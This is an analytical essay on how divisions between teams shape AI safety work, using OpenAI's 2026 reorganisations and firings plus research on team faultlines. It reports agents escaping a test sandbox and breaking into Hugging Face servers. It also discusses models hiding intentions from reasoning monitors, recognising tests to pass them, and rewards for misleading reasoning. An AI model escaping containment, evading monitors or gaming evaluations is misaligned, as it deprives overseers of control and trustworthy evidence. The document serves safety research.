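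The history of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, is harder to interpret. When news came out in April 2025 that the team's head had stepped down some weeks earlier, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared its work (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the team up. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that this arrangement is much the same as the one the Financial Times described, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to call it.

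In July 2026 OpenAI also merged its safety and research organisations, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. In a memo that WIRED saw, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. TNW reports that the merger was supposed to give safety staff a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) places the safety departures among wider changes before OpenAI sells shares to the public, so commercial pressure is also a plausible explanation.

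Nobody has tested such a merger at an AI company, but evidence from other teams suggests what it might do. If evaluators join the teams that train models, team membership no longer lines up with method, and the dormant faultline gets weaker. But an evaluator may then be the only one in her team. In O'Leary and Mortensen's student teams, a single remote member felt as close to the team as the others did. That closeness would help an evaluator work with her colleagues, but it could make her slower to say that a model the team has spent six months on isn't ready.

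### A dispute among safety staff

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a split among safety researchers, but it only partly fits.

One disagreement was about the design of new models. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains how a technique called recurrent depth could make this monitoring harder. A language model normally passes information forward through a series of layers and then produces a token, which is a word or part of one. With recurrent depth, the model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it can do more thinking before it writes anything. Two passes through 100 layers might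 work nearly as well as one pass through 200, and need less memory.

The three researchers wanted AI companies to agree not to make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but said he was also worried about monitoring. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders agree that keeping models monitorable needs a commitment from the whole industry.

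The two sides apparently shared much of a threat model but disagreed about how much risk a modest step added and what the company should do about it. Competition alone could produce this disagreement, because a company that gives up a more efficient design on its own bears the full disadvantage and can't stop its rivals from using the design.

The other disagreement was over how much access to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to help investigate after hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from third parties, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their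 jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

Both people in this disagreement were responsible for safety, but Glaese also had to protect the company's secrets. Anthropic made a similar choice when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems but told its employees not to share model architectures with them. Commercial secrecy therefore explains the friction at least as well as a division between camps does.

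The reasons for the dismissals are disputed. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't determine which account is correct.

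The dismissals could affect coordination whichever account is right. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in the matter, and OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. A survey by someone both sides trust would be more informative than either statement.

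### What a safety case needs from each team

Safety staff need each other's results most when they have to combine them into one argument, such as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as structured and defensible, so it has to hold up when people who didn't write it question it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like this documentation to be a full safety case, but accepts that this is still an aspiration and that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposed safeguards under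 alignment training, containment and monitoring, and notes that they don't cover deployment.

The guidelines imply that each claim in such a case depends on somebody else's work. The table shows some of these links. OpenAI doesn't assign the work to particular teams, so the last column is partly inference:

| Claim | Direct evidence | What it needs from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward misbehaviour | Checks of the training tasks and the automatic graders | Reports of loopholes that models have exploited |
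| The model behaves well | Results of behavioural tests | Estimates of how often it recognises a test |
| A monitor would catch misbehaviour | Trials of the monitor | Measurements of how much the model's written reasoning reveals |
| The model can't escape | Attempts to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment it runs in | Versions of the new model strong enough to make serious attempts |

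The third row contains another dependency. OpenAI recommends that automatic graders not see a model's written reasoning. If they did, the model could earn rewards for reasoning that looked good, and might learn to leave out anything a monitor would object to. The people running the monitor therefore depend on the people who built the graders, possibly months earlier. A change that made training slightly more efficient could ruin the monitor even if nobody changed the monitor itself.

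One team's finding can weaken another's evidence. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI reported the results of its capability and safety tests. Understanding AI quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's written reasoning, compared with previous models. OpenAI also found Astra significantly better at controlling that reasoning. So if a monitor caught 95% of planted misbehaviour in an older model, it may not catch 95% in Astra.

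An independent test cited by Understanding AI found that Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if the other model succeeded on 20% of tasks, its odds would be 0.25 and Astra's would be 2.15, a success rate of 68%. In this hypothetical case, Astra could complete many more tasks without leaving any written reasoning for a monitor to read.

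Interpretability could reduce this dependence on written reasoning if researchers could read a model's intentions from its internal activity. But Understanding AI reports that the field hasn't yet produced many practical techniques for supervising models. For now, people working on monitoring, evaluation and incident investigation may all rely on the same written record.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different functions, weighs the evidence and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Such a group can bring findings together, but it can only weigh those it receives. If an evaluator reports that a model passed a test and nobody reports that the model can recognise the test, the group may reach the wrong conclusion even though each team did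 its job well.

### How one result can be decisive and uninformative

An invented example shows how this could go wrong. An evaluator and an interpretability researcher both think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden harmful goal. The model then passes a long series of behavioural tests. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has such a goal, given that it passed, is

P(goal | pass) = P(pass | goal) × P(goal) / P(pass)

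Both assume that a model without a harmful goal always passes, so the denominator is 0.9 plus the chance that the model has the goal and passes.

The evaluator thinks a model with a harmful goal would almost certainly slip up somewhere, and gives it only a 1% chance of passing. The result therefore lowers her probability that the model has a harmful goal from 10% to 0.001 / 0.901, or about 0.1%, and she regards the question as settled. The interpretability researcher thinks such a model would recognise the tests and behave well, and gives it a 95% chance of passing, so his probability falls only to 0.095 / 0.995, or about 9.5%.

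Two researchers began with the same estimate of the danger and disagree only about how a dangerous model would behave during a test. More tests of the same kind won't resolve this, because each time the model passes, one becomes more confident that it is safe, while the other takes the pass as further evidence that it detects when it is being observed.

She might write "passed all alignment tests" in the safety case, and he might not read the section because he expects it to be worthless. The Safety Advisory Group would then see a strong result and no objection, and the release would go ahead on weak evidence. Or he might object and she might run more tests, and the release might wait for weeks without either of them changing their mind or getting better evidence.

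These two disagree about something a third team could measure, unlike the theorist and the experimenter, who meant different things by "fast". That team could train models to have hidden goals, put them through the same tests and count how many passed. If 30 out of 100 did, both would have a reason to replace their own figures with 30%, and the estimated danger would become 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3%. He could still object that planted goals are easier to find than ones that develop naturally, but they would then be arguing about how far to adjust a measurement.

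OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When employees began using it, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and added monitoring of long sequences of actions before letting a limited number of people use the model again. The case shows why someone might distrust a good test result, but OpenAI doesn't describe an argument between camps over those results, so it isn't an example of the disagreement above.

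### Why separate camps may be useful

Separate camps let a field prepare for more than one way AI could cause harm. Nobody knows which threat models are right, and a field that agreed too early might put nearly everyone to work on the wrong problem.

Imagine, with invented figures, 20 researchers and two possible threats. Threat A has a 60% chance of being the real one, and threat B has a 40% chance. Each researcher has an independent 10% chance of finding a defence against the threat they study, so n researchers find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If all 20 agree that A is more likely and work on it, they have an 88% chance of finding a defence against A, but the chance that it defends against the real threat is only 0.6 × 0.88, or 53%. If 12 work on A and eight work on B, the overall chance rises to 66%:

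0.6 × (1 − 0.9¹²) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9⁸) = 0.66

The gain comes from diminishing returns, since the twentieth person working on A adds much less than the first person working on B. The gain would be smaller if a defence needed a large team, because eight people might then achieve nothing.

But the gain depends on people studying different threats. As far as Arb Research's map of agendas can show, methods and threat models are only loosely related in alignment research. Three camps with different methods could all be preparing for the same kind of deception, while hardly anyone studies, say, how an obedient AI system could help start a war. The field would then be trying several methods against only one threat.

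A related argument is that separate teams make separate mistakes. OpenAI uses this reasoning about safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where it describes using several layers of protection so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. If a sandbox fails to stop 10% of escape attempts and a monitor misses 10%, both will fail on only 1% of attempts when their failures are independent. More generally, the chance that both fail is

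pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

where p and q are the two failure rates and r is the correlation between the failures. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance rises from 1% to 5.5%. If the two always fail together, it is 10%, and the second layer adds nothing.

Putting people in different teams doesn't guarantee a low correlation between their mistakes, even if the teams never meet. Suppose one team runs the monitor and another judges test results, and both read the model's written reasoning. A model that leaves its real intentions out of that reasoning can fool both teams at once. Their mistakes would be more independent if one team used evidence from the model's internal activity, and this wouldn't require the teams to have less contact.

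Some separation protects independence. If the people who train a model know exactly which tests it will face, they might adjust the training until the model passes them and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere. An outside assessor is also less likely to share a product team's hopes for a launch. Both cases call for separating specific information or incentives, but they give evaluators and interpretability researchers no reason to ignore each other's results.

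The portfolio argument also works better for research than for releases. A funder can back two incompatible theories and be satisfied if one is right, but a company that releases a model has to handle every serious threat at once. If there are five threats, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past its defence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. People who have spent years on different approaches therefore have to combine their results before a release.

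### How to recognise a harmful division

Nobody appears to have measured whether division into camps slows down or improves an alignment organisation's work. An observer could start by tracking how teams respond to results they need from other teams. For example, when monitoring researchers find that a new model reveals less in its written reasoning, people whose claim relies on the monitor could change the claim, explain why the finding doesn't affect it, or do nothing. Either of the first two responses is compatible with useful specialisation. If they often do nothing, the division is probably harmful, although they may just have too much to read. The observer could check by comparing how often they respond to findings from their own team and from other teams.

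Duplicated work is a less reliable sign, because two teams may test the same model on purpose to check each other's results. The duplication is wasteful when the teams learn of each other's work only after both have finished, especially if their methods were so similar that the second result adds little.

A stalled release is harder still to interpret from outside. OpenAI says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which could mean that everyone is waiting for a particular piece of evidence. To find out, the observer could ask each team separately what result would persuade them that the model was ready. If they name the same result, the delay has a purpose, but if the evaluators name a test that the interpretability researchers would disregard, the organisation could wait months without getting closer to a decision.

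Fast decisions and few arguments can mean that people are afraid to raise concerns. If Korbak is right that this has happened at OpenAI, there could be fewer disputes and shorter delays there while important findings go unmentioned. To find out, an observer would have to ask people in confidence whether they had recently withheld a safety concern, and from whom.

OpenAI's 2026 merger would be a good case for applying these measures, because the company said it wanted safety staff to have more influence over launches. Someone with access to its records could count how often safety findings changed launch decisions in the year before the merger and the year after. An increase wouldn't prove that the merger worked, because the models also changed over that period, as did the company's rules after the Hugging Face incident. But a decrease while the models were becoming more capable would be a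 reason to doubt that it worked.

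## What keeps subgroups working together

Two studies examined whether a divided team benefits when its subgroups talk to each other more, and their results were nearly opposite.

### More talk between subgroups

Lau and Murnighan (2005), in *Interactions Within Groups and Subgroups*, found that communication about work between subgroups was effective in groups with weak faultlines but not in groups with strong ones. If that is generally true, talking helps least in the teams where managers most want it to help. In the stacked team, for example, a call between London and Boston always connects people who differ in both field and office. They might spend most of the call explaining themselves and learn little they can use.

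The study also found that faultlines explained more of the variation in how members saw their group than diversity in any single attribute did. Members' views covered what they were learning, how satisfied they were, how well they expected the group to perform, and psychological safety, which is the feeling that you can speak up without being punished. According to Leicht-Deobald, Huettermann and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Demographic Faultlines*, people in the groups with strong faultlines felt safer and more satisfied, and had less personal conflict, than people in the other groups. Perhaps they liked having an ally. A manager therefore can't assume that members of a happy team are exchanging much across the divide.

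O. Szabó, Battiston and Koltai (2023), in *Faultlines, Familiarity, Communication*, used video from two escape rooms to observe how teams communicated, instead of relying on people's memories. Each team had an hour to find clues, solve puzzles and get out. The 40 teams had four or five members each and consisted of colleagues, friends or relatives who had come to play the game, not to take part in research. Assistants recorded who communicated with whom, including nods and jokes. The researchers used average silhouette width (ASW) to identify each team's potential subgroups from age, gender and education. On average, 59% of the communication was between subgroups.

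Only 14 teams escaped. Stronger faultlines went with a lower chance of escaping, but less so in teams that communicated more across the divide. In the researchers' model, one extra point of faultline strength changes the log-odds of escaping in a given minute by

−13.40 + 16.45c

where c is the share of communication between subgroups. ASW had a standard deviation of 0.24 in these teams, so multiplying by 0.24 and converting to odds shows what a faultline one standard deviation stronger would do:

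| Share of communication between subgroups | Odds of escaping are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 43% (one standard deviation below average) | 0.22 |
| 59% (average) | 0.41 |
| 75% (one standard deviation above average) | 0.77 |

The disadvantage disappears when the share reaches about 81%.

The same model also implies that more talk between subgroups could hurt. The estimated effect of raising the share of talk between subgroups is −11.39 + 16.45f, where f is faultline strength. This is positive only when f is above 0.69, and the average team scored 0.51. So communication between subgroups seems to have helped only teams with strong faultlines, while Lau and Murnighan found that it helped only groups with weak ones.

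The tasks may explain some of the difference in results. In an escape room, one person finds a code and another finds the lock it opens, so news from the other subgroup can be useful within seconds. News from another office might not affect a researcher's work for months. The outcomes also differed, since Lau and Murnighan measured members' perceptions and the escape-room study measured whether the team got out.

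The escape-room estimates are also fragile, because the model has 12 predictors and only 14 of its 2,255 team-minutes contain an escape. O. Szabó and colleagues also tested whether communication changed the effects of diversity in age, gender and education. In age-diverse teams, more communication between subgroups went with worse results.

The share of communication between subgroups also depends partly on their sizes. If everyone in a team of four talks equally to everyone else, 67% of the communication is between subgroups when the team consists of two pairs, but only 50% when it is split three and one. The researchers adjusted for the number of subgroups but not for their sizes. They also didn't assign some teams to communicate more, so a team's communication may have depended on how well the game was going.

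They suggest that managers encourage communication between subgroups when a task needs the whole team's knowledge. If the subgroups rarely talk, managers could instead give the team work that is easy to divide and have a coordinator combine the parts. This resembles how the physicists Galison studied exchanged predictions and measurements without agreeing on what an electron was.

### Roles and rewards that cut across subgroups

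Managers can change what team members have in common, even though they can't change a colleague's age or doctorate. If people who differ on one attribute share another, the boundary between them should matter less. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Marcus-Newhall and colleagues in which people showed less bias towards their own subgroup when roles cut across the subgroups than when roles matched them. A 1998 meta-analysis by Migdal and colleagues also found that cross-cutting categories reduced bias.

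A test of performance is more useful than a test of bias, because less bias doesn't necessarily mean better work. In *Facing differences with an open mind*, Homan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) had 58 diverse four-person teams carry out an interactive task under different reward structures. They found that teams whose rewards followed the differences between members performed worse than teams whose rewards cut across them.

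In the stacked team, a bonus for the more productive office would follow the existing division. Each theorist would gain from the other theorist's success and lose from the experimenters'. If the team instead paid bonuses to pairs of one theorist and one experimenter, everyone would have a reason to help somebody in the other city. Adding the paired bonus to the calculation as a third attribute lowers Fau from 1.0 to 0.67. But adding a difference in how people commute lowered it by the same amount, and few people would feel closer to a colleague because they both cycle to work. The formula can show that an attribute cuts across a faultline, but a manager still has to judge whether people will care about that attribute.

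Homan and colleagues studied only diverse teams, so their comparison of two reward structures doesn't show whether cross-cutting rewards made diverse teams as good as uniform ones. A study would also need uniform groups to test that, like the racially homogeneous ones that Sawyer, Houlette and Yeagley (2006) compared with convergent and crosscut groups in *Decision performance and diversity structure*.

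The largest study of cross-cutting roles covers whole companies. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues surveyed 5,495 employees at 82 German firms with fewer than 250 staff. They used ASW to divide each firm into subgroups by age and gender. One firm of 35 people, for instance, had 14 women with an average age of 30, 12 men with an average age of about 32, and nine men with an average age of 43. The researchers then measured how widely each subgroup was spread over the firm's departments:

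H = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of the subgroup that works in each department. If all nine of the older men work in IT, H is 0. If they are spread evenly over three departments, H is 0.67. Each firm's score is the average for its subgroups.

The researchers measured how attached people felt to their firm by asking a random quarter of employees how much they agreed with statements such as "I feel a strong sense of belonging to this organization". The head of human resources rated the firm's performance, and top managers rated its innovation.

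Overall, faultline strength had almost no correlation with attachment (−0.09). But this average hid two opposite relationships:

| How subgroups were spread over departments | Change in attachment when the faultline was one standard deviation stronger |
|---|---|
| Mostly in the same department (H about 0.34) | −0.31 standard deviations |
| Over several departments (H about 0.68) | +0.39 standard deviations |

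These are a fall of about 0.18 points and a rise of about 0.23 on the seven-point scale. Firms whose employees were more attached were also rated higher on performance and innovation. Through its link with attachment, the stronger faultline was associated with performance that was 0.10 standard deviations lower in the first kind of firm and 0.13 higher in the second. The figures for innovation were almost the same.

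Spreading a subgroup's members across departments can make a strong faultline useful as well as less harmful. Leicht-Deobald and colleagues argue that this happens because similar people in different departments can connect those departments. For example, if some of the young women in a firm's marketing, research and purchasing departments know each other, a question from research can reach purchasing informally. The researchers also argue that people want to feel distinctive as well as included. A subgroup that spans departments may let them feel both.

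A subgroup can also have a low H because its firm has hardly any departments. If everyone in a firm works in IT, H is 0 for every subgroup, even though department doesn't line up with age or gender. The 12 control variables in the main analysis don't include the firm's overall mix of functions, so part of the result could come from differences between specialised and varied firms.

The change of sign also applies to a minority of the firms. The relationship was clearly negative at the levels of H found in 16 firms and clearly positive at the levels found in 14. For the other 52, it could have been zero.

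The main data come from a single period, so causation might run the other way. A firm with high morale may find it easier to move people between departments. The researchers obtained new ratings of performance and innovation for 30 firms one or two years later and found the same main pattern. This makes it less likely that a passing good mood produced all the ratings, but an experiment that moved people between departments would be much stronger evidence.

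### Friendships, goals and beliefs

Friendships between members of different subgroups could help them work together even if the team's roles and rewards stay the same. Ren and colleagues found in 2015 that such friendships improved performance in teams with strong faultlines, according to Leicht-Deobald and colleagues. A theorist in the stacked team who is friends with an experimenter can ask her privately whether his objection to the experiment is silly, without people in either office having to defend a position.

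The escape-room study looks like evidence against the benefits of familiarity, because teams whose members had known each other longer did worse. In one model, each additional year of average acquaintance lowered the odds of escaping in a given minute by about 22%. Familiarity also didn't make faultlines less harmful. O. Szabó and colleagues suggest that old friends fell into communication habits that didn't suit an unfamiliar task.

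But teammates can have known each other for a long time on average without having friends in the other subgroup. Suppose two couples play together as a team. Each couple has been together for 20 years, and the couples met a year ago. Two of the team's six pairs have known each other for 20 years and four for one year, so the average is 7.3 years, slightly above the average in the study. Nearly all of that history is within the couples. A research team in which each office has worked together for years could also have little shared history between offices, and a high average would hide this.

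It may be hard to create friendships across a faultline deliberately. In 2007 Lynda Gratton, Andreas Voigt and Tamara Erickson recommended that leaders of divided teams focus on tasks first and relationships later. This order makes some sense for the stacked team. At a dinner on the first evening, the theorists would probably talk to each other about theory. After a month of fixing the same code, a theorist and an experimenter would have something in common to talk about. The leader could reasonably switch once people have started to ask for colleagues in the other office by name, instead of "someone in Boston".

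Shared objectives may also help. O. Szabó and colleagues list van Knippenberg and colleagues' 2011 study of shared objectives among those that found a factor that reduces the harm from faultlines. In Szabó and colleagues' own study, every team had a very clear shared objective, to get out of a room within an hour, but stronger faultlines were still associated with failure. The shared goal could have reduced the harm without removing it, but the study had no teams without a shared goal for comparison.

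A research objective is usually much vaguer than getting out of a room. Everyone in an alignment group may want "to know whether the model is safe" while disagreeing about what would establish it. "Find out by March whether the monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage" is an easier goal to share, because an evaluator and an interpretability researcher can both tell whether they have done it, even if they disagree about how much a good result would reassure them.

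Beliefs about diversity could matter as well. A team that sees its mix of training as useful has less reason to take a strange question as hostile. Chung, Liao and colleagues (2015) tested a similar idea in *Cracking but Not Breaking*, with 1,652 managers in 76 work units. They measured how supportive each unit was of diversity, called its diversity climate, and how loyally the managers behaved towards the organisation.

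Managers in units with stronger gender faultlines showed less loyal behaviour, but a supportive climate reduced this disadvantage. Faultlines based on job function had benefits, which a supportive climate increased. This fits the earlier evidence that differences in training can be useful, and suggests that a team gains more from these differences when its members welcome them. However, loyalty is not the same as performance, since an experimenter can defend her laboratory to outsiders and still ignore the theorists' comments on her drafts.

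### Remedies that leave room for disagreement

A board of directors may be relieved when its factions agree, but a research group could lose something valuable, especially if nobody knows which threat model is right. Its members need to use each other's results and understand each other's objections, but they don't need to reach the same conclusion. The studies of remedies used companies, small teams and escape-room players, so any conclusions about alignment groups are inferences.

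Mixed project teams are probably the best-supported option, because they make roles cut across methods. In an alignment group of four interpretability researchers, four evaluators and four theorists, there are 66 pairs of people. If each method has its own project, 18 pairs share both a method and a project, and the other 48 share neither. If the group instead runs four projects with one person from each method, 18 pairs share a method, 12 share a project, and 36 share neither. Each person then shares a method or a project with five colleagues instead of three.

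The disadvantage, as with a merger like OpenAI's, is that each evaluator would be the only one on her project and might hesitate to object. A weekly meeting of all four evaluators would let her check an objection with the others before raising it. The group would then keep some of the support that subgroups provide, without each project belonging to a single subgroup.

Mixed teams could also reduce the disagreement that the group wanted to keep. A theorist who works with two experimenters every day for a year may come to share their assumptions. That's fine if they persuaded him, but less useful if he just got tired of being the only person who objected.

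Hiring across attributes works more slowly. Spreading hires over disciplines and offices, as in the earlier calculation, keeps those attributes from lining up. Doing the same for threat models is harder because a manager can't learn them from a CV. She could ask candidates how they expect AI to cause harm, but they might tell her what they think she believes. It may be more practical to avoid recruiting everyone for one method from the same laboratory or circle of friends. If method and threat model are as loosely related as they seem, a group that recruits widely may get a fair mix of threat models without asking candidates about their beliefs.

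Writing down threat models could resolve misunderstandings that neither hiring nor project assignments would fix. For example, the evaluator and the interpretability researcher who read the same test result differently could have written down beforehand how likely they thought a model with a hidden goal was to pass. They would have seen that the tests couldn't settle their disagreement, and could have agreed on an experiment that might.

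If a group collects one statement from "the theorists" and one from "the evaluators," people will have to smooth over disagreements within each camp, and the request will remind everyone of the division. Individual statements would show whether the theorists agree with each other. If they don't, their colleagues have less reason to treat them as a bloc. But if method and threat model coincide closely in that group, even individual statements could activate the faultline by showing people a division they hadn't noticed. That could make the group harder to manage, even though it would be better informed.

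Joint tasks let people test their disagreements against external evidence. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, for example, teams with different methods looked for a hidden objective in the same model. The organisers could check the teams' answers because they knew the objective, whereas in ordinary safety work nobody can look up whether a model has a hidden goal.

The auditing game did not test team cohesion, so we can't know from it whether researchers trusted other methods more afterwards or went on to ask each other for help. A contest between teams with different methods might even strengthen the division between them, because credit for winning would be divided along existing subgroup lines, as rewards were in Homan and colleagues' worse-performing teams.

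Mixing the methods within each team would avoid this, but it would make it harder to tell which method had found the answer. A group could start with single-method teams and then switch to mixed ones. In the first round, people would write down what they had found and how confident they were. Working separately at this stage would keep the teams' mistakes fairly independent. In the second round, the mixed teams would use everyone's notes to try to agree on a single answer. This would show whether an interpretability researcher could persuade an evaluator with evidence, and what the evaluator still doubted afterwards.

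A large organisation could also use such a game to test whether mixed teams improve working relationships. It could randomly assign researchers to either mixed or single-method teams for the whole game and give all the teams the same model to investigate. Before the game and six months later, it would ask everyone whom they had recently consulted about their work, and collect each person's threat model privately. If people from the mixed teams consulted more colleagues who used other methods, and their threat models remained as varied as before, the game would have improved working relationships without making people think alike.
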